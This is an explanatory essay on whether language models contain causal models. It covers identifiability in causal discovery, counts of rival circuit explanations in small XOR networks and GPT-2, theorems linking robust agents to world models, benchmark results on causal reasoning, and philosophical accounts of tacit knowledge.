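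Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, gives a general definition for causal models. Let M₀ be the true model, P(M) the distribution of observations that a model M produces, and Q(M) the answer to the researcher's question if M is true. The answer is identifiable if:

Q(M) = Q(M₀) for every model M that fits the assumptions and has P(M) = P(M₀)

Models that fit the evidence equally well form an equivalence class. The answer is identifiable if it is the same for every model in the class, even if the models differ in other ways. In the example without the 25% assumption, the class contains every pair of scores that adds up to 9, so the total is identifiable but the individual scores are not.

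In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues apply the same idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only candidate that meets the chosen standards.

Having several explanations is often harmless. Two may differ only in their variable names, in whether 1 stands for "yes" or "no", or in how much detail they give about the same process. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Explanations that differ only in where they put the algorithm may not really conflict, because a network might calculate the same value twice. The clearest conflicts are between explanations that predict different results for the same intervention.

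### What causal discovery can recover

Causal discovery is the study of how to infer causal graphs from data. In an example from Ni, X affects Y and Y affects W, so the graph is X→Y→W. Each effect is linear, and each variable has independent, normally distributed noise. X and W are correlated, but X doesn't help predict W once Y is known.

Two other graphs can produce exactly the same data: X←Y→W and X←Y←W. Changing X affects W only in the original graph. Even unlimited observations therefore can't establish whether X affects W at all, but interventions can:

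| Graph | Variables that change if somebody changes X | Variables that change if somebody changes Y |
|---|---|---|
| X→Y→W | Y and W | W |
| X←Y→W | none | X and W |
| X←Y←W | none | X |

Changing Y separates all three graphs, while changing X leaves the last two in the same equivalence class. The arrows can also be identified from observations alone if we assume that the noise is not normally distributed, or that it has the same variance for every variable. But a hidden cause of both X and Y can make the effect of X look stronger or weaker than it is, without changing the pattern that suggested the graph.

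Inside a language model, the direction of influence is usually clear, because earlier layers affect later ones. Identifying the variables is harder, because nobody knows in advance which parts of a hidden state they are. Causal representation learning studies when researchers can recover both hidden variables and the graph that connects them.

Data can't single out one hidden structure without further assumptions. Joshi and colleagues explain that if a set of hidden variables reproduces the data, any invertible mixture of them does so equally well. For example, if a solution has one variable for speech and one for music, a solution that blends speech and music in both variables fits equally well. Renaming or rescaling variables leaves the graph unchanged, but Ni points out that rotating them can change which connections are zero, and so change the graph.

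Paired data can narrow the set of possible structures. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns from pairs of examples differing in an unknown set of concepts. If its assumptions hold, the method recovers the concepts that vary, but not their order or scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. The scores problem has a similar difficulty if the increase is always 25%, because the first-period score, the increase and the second-period score are then always in the ratio 4:1:5.

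Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove that interventions can be enough in a linear model. The observations X are a mixture of hidden variables Z:

X = BZ and Z = AᵀZ + ν

B describes the mixing, A contains the strengths of the arrows between hidden variables, and ν is independent noise. The graph and the variables are identifiable, apart from the variables' order and scale, under these conditions:

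- The graph has no cycles, and the mixing loses no information about Z.
- Researchers have data with no intervention and data from several interventions, each of which fixes one or more hidden variables. They don't need to know which ones.
- For any two variables, one intervention fixes the first but not the second, and another fixes the second but not the first.
- The data cover two levels of noise, and the ratio of the two noise variances is different for every variable.

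Just ten interventions could meet the third condition for 252 variables, if a different set of five of them fixed each variable.

The scores problem doesn't meet all of these conditions, because the increase is the product of two variables rather than a weighted sum, and the total has no noise of its own. There is also no general reason to expect a language model's hidden states to meet them.

Other theorems make different assumptions. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) doesn't require linear mixing, but assumes that the causal mechanisms vary enough between settings. The full graph is then identifiable, although each recovered variable may still be mixed with some of its parents. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) applies a theorem of this kind to concepts in language models, assuming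 that the concepts have few direct influences on one another. If that assumption is false, the method may still produce a graph, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the graph is correct.

### Counting explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

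They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still computed XOR without error after they deleted everything else. They found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. There were 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total, not counting those that only swapped the labels 0 and 1.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using swaps to look for each one in the network. Both algorithms matched perfectly in at least one place. In total, there were 159 perfect minimal mappings, not counting mappings that merely extend others.

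A circuit from another XOR network of the same size has 24 interpretations and shows how rival ones arise. In several of them, one neuron in the second hidden layer, P, is 1 if the inputs are equal, and another, Q, is 1 if they differ. In one algorithm the output depends on P, whose value is reversed, and in the other it depends on Q, whose value is copied.

| Situation | P | Q | Output if it reverses P | Output if it copies Q |
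|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs are equal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs differ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inputs are equal, but a researcher sets P to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

P and Q always have opposite values in ordinary runs, so both algorithms fit those runs perfectly. But the algorithms predict different results for the intervention in the last row, so running it would rule out at least one of them. Some of the thousands of interpretations therefore make conflicting predictions, and a further experiment could eliminate some of them.

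Others arise because the method allows only two values per neuron. In the first hidden layer of this circuit, two neurons each have at least three levels of activity, depending on whether none, one or both of the inputs are 1. A neuron's label is "not both" or "neither", depending on where the cutoff between the two values is set. The 24 interpretations include versions with these labels swapped between the two neurons, but both versions are compatible with a fuller description in which each neuron counts the 1s.

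Some of the matches found through swaps are also harmless variants. In this network, four of 56 possible formulas for XOR matched. One of them combines "at least one" with "not both", and another uses the same neurons for "neither" and "both". The raw counts are therefore higher than the number of truly different explanations, but two conflicting explanations are enough to show that the standards don't guarantee a unique one.

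As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Part of this growth comes from multiplication, since ten neurons with two possible labels each allow 1,024 combinations. Among networks with at least one explanation, none had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

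Training a network to compute more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this because a network with more tasks has to use its neurons more efficiently. Language models do far more tasks than these networks, which suggests fewer explanations, but they are also much larger, which suggests more.

XOR is also an unusually weak test because it has only four combinations of inputs. A language task offers many more chances to expose a wrong explanation. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that language models may be different, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale needs to show why.

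### Several circuits in one language model

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can look for a second one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of connections in GPT-2 that perform the same task, continuing "Ben gave it to" with "Ana". Each set solved the task perfectly with all other connections disabled. The sets contain 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. The search method was designed to find different sets by penalising overlap.

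Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally has several mechanisms for the same task. But removing either set from the full model cut accuracy to about 46%, even though more than 90% of the other set remained. So a set that works in isolation may not operate as a separate mechanism in the full model. Choosing which of about 32,000 connections to keep is also a very flexible search, so running it on an untrained model would be a useful control.

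Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying sequences of common or rare words. The circuits contained different connections, but circuits found with rare words also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in separate models trained to follow two different rules, so weak tests alone don't explain the similarity found in the Pythia models.

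*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reached a less reassuring result by varying the analysis. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 Small and the task with Ana and Ben. For 7,561 of them, a program turned the resulting circuit into a statement about its size and location. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. About 48% placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones. Even among circuits of the same size, the location differed in 27% of pairs. The circuits also behaved too differently to be interchangeable. Together, the two studies suggest that researchers have to test in each case whether different circuits are equivalent.

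Some differences between circuits also come from the inputs used to find them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same tasks across three models, and circuits found on one variant often failed on another. Two different circuits may therefore both be correct, each for its own kind of input.

Of these experiments, the one in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) is the closest to multi-step reasoning. In one problem, the model has to get from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz replaced the activity of 12 neurons with their activity on a question whose answer is Simba, which changed the model's answer from Scar to Simba. Across such problems, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the chosen neurons. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the model's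 preference in 3 of 10 problems in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third.

These subsets may be parts of one mechanism rather than rival mechanisms. The neurons' effects are roughly additive, so each subset might carry enough of a shared signal to tip a close decision. Consistent with this, separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 problems where the model's preference was weak, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz treats this comparison as exploratory because the cutoff between weak and strong was set after some of the results had been seen.

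### Applying the framework to a reasoning graph

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state three things with every claim about a model's internals: the quantity they want to know, the interventions they allow, and the equivalence class, which is the set of structures that fit the evidence equally well. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

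For the claim that a model has a reasoning graph, the evidence from hiding expressions in *KisMATH* falls well short of what the claim needs:

| | Evidence from hiding expressions | What the claim would need |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Uncertainty about the first token of the answer | Effect of each internal variable on each of the others, with the rest held fixed |
| Interventions | Hiding parts of the written solution | Swaps of specified internal states, preferably within their normal range |
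| Equivalence class | Any process that uses the expressions, including one that copies the last number | Structures that differ only in names, scale or level of detail |

Even swaps may fail to distinguish between conflicting graphs. Unrestricted maps, and sometimes linear ones, could match the same network to two algorithms, one that adds the two scores and one that doubles the first score and then adds the increase. For example, suppose a network stores the first-period score, f, and the increase, i, in separate directions, and later layers calculate 2f + i. Both algorithms predict the same total whenever a researcher changes f or i.

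One linear map recovers the second-period score, f + i. Setting that score to 10 while keeping f at 4 changes i to 6 and the total to 14, as the first algorithm predicts. Another linear map recovers the doubled score, 2f. Setting that to 16 while keeping i at 1 changes the total to 17, as the second algorithm predicts. Both algorithms pass, although their graphs have different intermediate steps.

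To choose between structures that fit the same evidence, researchers need a further assumption about what counts as a variable. For example, they might require one component of the network to calculate the second-period score and a later component to read it. Researchers who claim that a model has a particular reasoning graph should therefore specify which alignment maps they allow and what they count as a step.

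### Certainty about a test score

Better statistics can't fill this gap. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a way to measure the uncertainty in a score from interventions. Researchers first specify which inputs and interventions they will sample, then score each result from 0 to 1. The method calculates a range for the average score that remains valid even if they check the results repeatedly and stop when they like what they see.

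Asiaee applied it to five GPT-2 circuits for the task with Ana and Ben, using this score:

recovery = (score after restoring the circuit − score on the altered prompt) ÷ (score on the original prompt − score on the altered prompt)

The five circuits had between 3 and 13 attention heads, and their average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972. About 100 to 120 samples were enough to certify, with 95% confidence, that each recovered at least 0.90. The smaller circuits may be parts of the larger ones, but since all five pass, the certificate doesn't show which of them, if any, is the complete mechanism. Asiaee says that the method addresses estimation and leaves identification open.

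The certificate also depends on the chosen interventions. For one simplified version of a network that recognises digits, agreement with the original was about 99% when each test swapped an average of one tenth of the retained units, but 69% when it swapped half.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, bring identifiability into the statistics. Let D be the average information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false, using the best mix of allowed experiments. If α is the acceptable probability of certifying a false claim, a procedure that is sure to certify the true claim eventually needs, on average:

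number of trials ≥ log(1/α) ÷ D

With natural logarithms, an α of 0.05 and a D of 0.1, this is about 30 trials. If D is 0, no number of trials is enough. He and colleagues give an example of two networks that differ in whether they contain feedback but respond identically to every input at the time of measurement, so tests of inputs and outputs alone can't tell them apart. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

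One study certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models. One kind of claim is that some set of attention heads, no larger than a given size, carries the answer. A researcher can be certain of such a claim even if several sets carry the answer, because the claim doesn't require that only one set does.

### Does uniqueness matter?

On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict and control the model for some purpose, so several incompatible explanations are acceptable if they all do this. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

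*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a realist view on which a network implements a particular algorithm and researchers should try to find it. They may use simplicity to choose among candidates that fit equally well, but this doesn't always work. In one of the paper's examples, a symmetry of the network swaps the two simplest explanations, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rank them equally. Realists can reply that a fact may exist even if nobody can identify it. In the XOR circuit, for example, the output depends on P and Q in the same way whether or not anyone has tested it.

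Joshi and colleagues accept that explanations serve purposes but object to judging them only by success on chosen tasks. Such success carries over to new situations only if the evidence rules out explanations that work on those tasks and fail elsewhere. Pragmatists therefore need some identifiability, though often less than realists do. For example, steering a model may require identifying only the group of directions that contains several related concepts, while editing one piece of knowledge requires separating it from other knowledge.

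Similarly, in the scores problem, either algorithm will do for predicting the total after a change to the first-period score or the increase, but somebody who wants to correct a faulty second-period score inside the network needs to know whether the network calculates that score at all and which later parts use it. *KisMATH*'s conclusion is about the structure itself, so a rival structure that makes the same predictions through different steps would count against it even if the difference had no practical use.

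## Arguments from competent behaviour to an internal causal model

Some researchers argue that any agent that performs well enough in enough different situations must contain a model of its world. If so, we could establish from an agent's behaviour that it has a causal model, without access to its hidden states.

### The good regulator theorem

The cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a 1970 paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but their proof supports much less. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof covers only regulators that aren't "unnecessarily complex". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that the "model" in the theorem is just a fixed rule for choosing actions, which could prescribe the same action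 in every state.

Virgo and colleagues prove a broader theorem using a different notion of a model. If an agent can keep itself and its surroundings within a set of acceptable states, an observer can assign beliefs about the surroundings to the agent's internal states, and these beliefs will change consistently as new input arrives. But the beliefs depend partly on the observer's choices and can be trivial. For example, a heater with no thermostat would count as a good regulator in a climate so cold that a room stays comfortable only with the heating always on.

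### Adapting to a changed environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a stronger result about agents that adapt to change. The environment is a set of variables, including all their common causes, connected by a causal graph. The agent may observe some of these variables. It makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and on some of the variables.

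An intervention then changes the environment by fixing a variable, or by changing its value with a rule that depends only on that value, such as adding 2. The intervention can also be picked at random from several of these, with known probabilities. The agent knows what the change is but can't practise in the new environment. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent's regret is how far the average payoff of its policy falls below that of the best possible policy. Two further assumptions are that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the payoff, and that the best decision depends on how likely the different values of those variables are.

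In almost all environments, if the agent chooses optimally after every such change, its choices determine the graph and probabilities of all the variables that affect the payoff. The exceptions require exact coincidences, such as a variable that affects the spread of the payoffs but never their average. If regret is small but not zero, the choices determine an approximate model, which may lack weak arrows and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret.

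For example, suppose a courier chooses each morning between a van and a bicycle. The van pays 1 if the road is icy and 0 if it is dry, and the bicycle pays 1 if it is dry and 0 if it is icy. The road is icy with probability 0.8 if nobody has gritted it and 0.3 if somebody has. The courier sees neither the grit nor the ice before choosing. An observer who knows the payoffs, but not these probabilities, can recover them from the courier's choices:

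1. The observer offers a lottery. With probability q, nobody grits the road, and otherwise somebody makes sure that it is dry. The van's average advantage over the bicycle is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the first case and −1 in the second.
2. The courier should switch vehicles when 0.6q − (1 − q) = 0, which gives q = 0.625. The observer finds this switching point by trying different values of q.
3. From the switching point, the observer calculates the van's advantage on an ungritted road as (1 − 0.625)/0.625 = 0.6. If p is the probability of ice, this advantage is p − (1 − p), so p is 0.8.
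4. A second lottery, between a gritted road and one that is certainly icy, has a switching point of about 0.714. The same calculation gives a probability of ice of 0.3 on a gritted road.

The two probabilities differ, so gritting affects ice. Because the graph has no cycles, ice can't also affect gritting. If a lottery that leaves gritting alone shows that the probability of ice is 0.7, then the road is gritted on 20% of days. With more variables, the observer works backward from the payoff to its causes, and then to their causes.

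*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect the environment, such as a robot that moves objects.

### Pursuing many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues consider an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment. At each step, the agent sees which of a finite number of states the environment is in, and the agent's action determines the probability of each next state. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences.

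Suppose an observer wants to know how often an action in one state leads to a particular next state. The agent must use its first move to choose between two goals, and then take the action 50 times. One goal is that at most k attempts lead to that next state, and the other is that more than k do. If the true probability is 0.3, a good agent's choice changes when k is about 15, so the observer can estimate the probability as 15/50.

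Let n be the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle, and suppose it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent that can handle 51 sub-goals, and at most 0.05 for one that can handle 201. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best one must handle 101 sub-goals to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

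The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so we cannot infer anything about the probabilities from its choices.

The recovered model also contains less information than a full causal graph. It predicts what follows an action, but if two variables change in the same step, it usually can't show which affects the other. Adapting to a new environment therefore requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

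Two later papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or can't see the whole environment. For the partly random agents, the estimates still become exact as the goals get longer, provided δ is below one half. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that don't know which of several environments they are in. If two environments require different actions at the same place, a nearly optimal agent's memory on reaching that place must usually differ between them.

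This statement is about an internal state, which brings it closer to implemented structure. But a memory that distinguishes two environments needn't contain the dynamics of either. To show that an observer can decode the dynamics, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the memory is good enough to predict the results of many one-step tests, which is already close to the conclusion.

### What an agent's choices leave open

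Richens and Everitt describe a robust agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone who has one could calculate the other. The agent need not store a graph. The courier could use a table with entries such as "van if q is above 0.625". An observer can derive the effect of grit from the table, but no entry gives that effect, and the courier never calculates it. Richens, Abel and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't establish whether an agent uses the model for planning, or what the agent knows.

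Geiger, Harding and Icard compare such results with the theorem that unrestricted maps can match any algorithm to any network. Competent behaviour can narrow down the kinds of agent that could produce it. But the results don't restrict the mapping between the agent and the causal model, or specify how the agent's internal states realise or represent the causal structure.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes the information a system has from the computation it performs, and argues that a definition of reasoning shouldn't require a world model. A calculator, for example, can carry out a long derivation without a model of anything outside itself.

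The guarantee also weakens if the agent faces fewer changes. Suppose the courier's only tests are ordinary mornings, mornings after gritting and mornings without it. The rule "take the van unless somebody gritted the road" is then optimal. We can infer from this rule that gritting makes ice less likely, but not the exact probabilities, because the rule would also be optimal if they were 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.8 and 0.3. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes will have learned some causal relations but not the whole model.

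The theorem is also hard to apply to written mathematics. It is about one environment, whose structure the agent must have learned before the test, whereas each mathematics problem has its own graph, usually given in the prompt. Good answers would therefore show that the model can work out the consequences of many different graphs, rather than that it had learned a particular graph beforehand.

### Causal parrots

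The opposing view is that language models give correct causal answers by repeating causal facts from their training text. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models "cannot be causal" and describe how they could seem to be. In a "meta" causal model, the variables stand for causal facts, such as the fact that grit reduces ice, rather than for things such as grit and ice. Sentences stating such facts occur together in text, and a language model can learn these patterns like any others. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that this explains why language models sometimes succeed at causal inference. They also report evidence that the models of the time were weak even at repeating causal facts.

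This doesn't contradict Richens and Everitt. A parrot that correctly answers "Does gritting a road reduce ice?" could still choose the wrong vehicle in the lotteries, and then it wouldn't be the kind of agent their theorem describes. It could even list every arrow in a graph without being able to work out the effect of an intervention.

Repetition is a weaker explanation when the training data contain no causal statements. In *Models with a Cause*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) trained transformers on artificial sequences from mixtures of random processes. The transformers learned which parts of a sequence are independent of one another once other parts are known, a property that causal discovery methods rely on. They learned to rank the probabilities correctly but not to estimate them exactly. This is evidence that transformers can learn some of what causal discovery needs without reading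 about causes, but it is not evidence that they infer a causal graph.

### Good answers without a coherent model

Even when nobody has told a model the facts, it can also predict well and still lack a coherent picture of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The transformers nearly always proposed legal turns. But a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after two routes that end at the same junction, and should distinguish routes that end at different ones. The transformers often failed these tests. A map reconstructed from their proposed routes contained streets that don't exist, and forced detours made the models much worse at reaching their destinations. A detour is an intervention on the route, so these models fail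 the kind of test that the theorems require agents to pass.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer to predict simulated orbits, which it did accurately, and then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. The formulas that best described its predicted forces looked little like Newton's law of gravitation and differed between samples of solar systems. The model had apparently learned to predict orbits without relying on a single law.

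Another test, used in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025), checks whether a model's causal answers agree with one another. Suppose switch A affects lamp C only through switch B. If turning on A raises the probability that B is on by 0.5, and turning on B raises the probability that C is on by 0.8, then turning on A must raise the probability that C is on by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If a model gives 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 for these three effects, at least one answer must be wrong, and a researcher can see this without knowing the true values. But consistent answers can all be wrong, so researchers also compare them with the true effects. Maasch and colleagues found that errors increased with the complexity of the causal paths for every model they tested except OpenAI's o1.

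### Results on 2026 models

Several evaluations from 2026 test newer models, but their results are hard to interpret. *Caliper* (2026) replaces the meaningful names in causal questions with placeholders. Accuracy fell in 39 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. Nine frontier models released between 2024 and 2026 lost 29.6 percentage points on the CRASS benchmark and 18.0 on e-CARE. Both benchmarks ask about everyday causes and effects, so the placeholders remove information needed for the answer, and a person couldn't work out what would follow from "A did B to C" either.

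Renaming is a fairer test when the question supplies all the relevant relations. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) describes earlier results from Corr2Cause, a benchmark on inferring causes from stated correlations. Seventeen language models did little better than chance. Models trained further on the task did well on similar questions, but their accuracy collapsed when researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions. This suggests that they had learned patterns in the wording from that training.

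*METER* (2026) asks models to identify causes, predict the effects of interventions and answer counterfactual questions about a given context. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the reasoning model Qwen3-Next-Thinking answered 72.5% of the counterfactual questions correctly, compared with 66.3% for the version without reasoning training. People averaged 91.0%. On the easier task of identifying causes, models without reasoning training were competitive with reasoning models. Reasoning training therefore seems to help most with working out consequences, an ability that a model would lack if it only repeated what it had seen in its training text.

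*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests open-ended counterfactual questions in which consequences spread through several interacting processes. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. Answers also earn credit for covering enough of the consequences, so a low score might reflect omissions as well as causal errors. These scores and those from *METER* may understate what the newest models can do.

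A low score can also result from a flawed benchmark. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports results on CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 48.6% and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1% with reasoning, both close to chance. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, scored 79.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol is unlikely to be only slightly better at causal reasoning than GPT-3.5-turbo, and a random forest is unlikely to be better than both. The questions or the answer key may be faulty, and the classifier may have learned patterns left by the program that generated the questions.

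### The hardest behaviour to explain without a causal model

A high rate of correct answers after new combinations of interventions on unfamiliar graphs would be the behaviour hardest to explain without an internal causal model. The variables should have invented names, and the prompt should give the function for each one, so that the model can't rely on recalled facts about them. Combining interventions matters because a model might otherwise learn the effect of each one separately and add the effects together.

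In the scores problem, the total is originally 9. Raising only the percentage from 25 to 50 makes it 10, and raising only the first-period score from 4 to 8 makes it 18. Adding the two gains, 1 and 9, to the original total gives 19. But making both changes together raises the increase to 4, the second-period score to 12 and the total to 20. If the increase is also fixed at 3, the percentage no longer matters and the total is 19. To get both answers right, a model has to account for which influences still operate.

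Memorising every combination quickly becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. With 20 binary variables, a tester can leave each one alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations for a single graph. A model that correctly answered a random sample of these on many new graphs would almost certainly be computing consequences in a way that is consistent with the graphs' arrows.

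That computation could still take place in the written reasoning. A model that writes down every intermediate value only has to apply one function at a time and find the right inputs in the text. To test what happens inside the model, researchers would have to ask for the answer without written steps and keep the paths short enough for the network's layers to handle. Even then, they could not tell from correct answers which intermediate steps the network uses.

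## When a structure counts as possessed or represented

Philosophers of language faced a similar problem long before language models. People speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar, and several sets of rules can describe the same sentences. It is unclear what it would mean for a speaker to have one set rather than another.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished behaviour that a rule correctly describes from behaviour that a rule guides, which requires the rule to be among its causes. Quine thought a rule could guide only a person who knows it and can state it. The linguist Noam Chomsky had proposed an intermediate case, in which speakers follow rules that they can't state. Quine asked what evidence could favour one such set of rules over another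 that fits the same sentences.

Gareth Evans (1981) answered with a toy language, and a smaller one makes the same point. It has three names, "ba", "ko" and "lu", for Ana, Ben and Cleo, and three verbs, "mip", "tor" and "zan", for sleeping, singing and running. "Ba mip" means that Ana sleeps. One theory of this language lists the meanings of all nine sentences. Another has seven axioms, or basic statements, with one for each of the six words and one for the rule that a name followed by a verb means that the person does that thing. For each sentence, both theories give the same meaning.

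Evans proposed that a speaker tacitly knows an axiom if a single underlying state explains all the abilities the axiom predicts. Tacit knowledge of "ba" would be one state that helps explain why the speaker understands "ba mip", "ba tor" and "ba zan". Martin Davies (1987) developed this into a general demand that the causal structure inside the speaker mirror the structure of the theory's derivations. If two derivations use the same axiom, one state should be at work in both abilities. Evans looked for evidence in how speakers acquire and lose abilities, and Davies added how they revise them:

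| Event | Speaker with a state for each sentence | Speaker with a state for each word |
|---|---|---|
| Learns "ba mip", "ba tor" and "ko mip" | Doesn't understand "ko tor" | Understands "ko tor" |
| Loses one state through injury | Loses one sentence | Loses three sentences |
| Learns from "ba mip" that "mip" now means eating | Changes one sentence | Changes three sentences |

Revision can also distinguish theories that are more alike. Suppose a third theory has no separate rule for combining words, because its axiom for each verb includes how to combine that verb with a name. If usage changes so that every sentence is about yesterday, a speaker with a separate rule can revise that one rule, while a speaker without one has to revise the axioms for three verbs.

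The 2020 essay *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* explains why Davies didn't rely on loss alone. Imagine a speaker who stores each sentence in its own memory cell, in a grid with a row for each name and a column for each verb. Each row and column has its own supply of nutrients. If the supply to the "ba" row fails, the speaker loses all three "ba" sentences, just as if a single state for "ba" had been lost. But the speaker has no such state, and correcting the cell for "ba mip" would leave "ko mip" unchanged. The essay also raises the objection that an equally contrived mechanism might imitate the pattern of revision.

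Experiments on neural networks have the same strengths and weaknesses. If removing a component damages several abilities at once, the component may only have been something they all needed. Swapping a value is closer to revision, because it changes the value instead of removing it.

### Objections to tacit knowledge

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, asks why anyone should describe such states with axioms about meaning when the list of nine sentences would do equally well, with a note that one state helps to explain all three sentences with "ba". According to the 2020 essay, Alexander Miller replied that a theory which has to produce the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever else it describes. Wright's objection has less force against a successful swap in a network. A researcher who knows only that a component affects the total can't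 predict that the total will become 14 when the component's value changes to 10. To predict that, the researcher has to treat the component's state as a score.

Wright also points out that Evans's version of the language, with ten names and ten predicates, needs 21 axioms, while Evans describes only 20 states. The rule for combining words has no state of its own, because a speaker with the other 20 combines words correctly. Evans also defines the state for a name by what the speaker would do given the states for predicates, and the state for a predicate by what the speaker would do given the states for names. Wright considers this an unsatisfactory way to specify either kind of state.

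Another objection, which Evans accepted, is that none of this amounts to belief. Wright gives the example of a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. A person who believes the food is poisonous can avoid it, warn the family, or take small doses to build up resistance. The belief can serve many projects, depending on what else the person believes and wants, whereas the rat's disposition only leads it to avoid the food. A speaker's state for "ba" is like the rat's disposition, because its only use is in understanding sentences with "ba". The essay concludes that tacit knowledge isn't a form of knowledge.

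### Tacit knowledge in language models

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets aside that dispute about the word and applies Davies's account to language models. A system conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule. It has tacit knowledge of the rule if one internal structure, which Davies calls a causal common factor, operates in all the cases the rule covers. It has explicit knowledge if it retrieves a stored statement of the rule. These levels correspond roughly to dependence, implemented structure and represented structure, in that order. A lookup table that answers every altered solution correctly only conforms, while a calculator wired for the scores problem has tacit knowledge of its rules. A model could therefore have tacit "knowledge", the word used in the title of *KisMATH*, of a solution's structure without representing the graph.

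Davies doubted that neural networks could qualify. A network's pattern of activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no shared feature of the input guarantees that the same internal process handles both. Budding replies that it is enough for language models to place inputs with similar meanings close together. As evidence, Budding cites Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited a language model so that it located the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts unchanged, as we would expect if one common factor handled all the sentences about the tower's location.

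Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the fact, which may have been in several layers.

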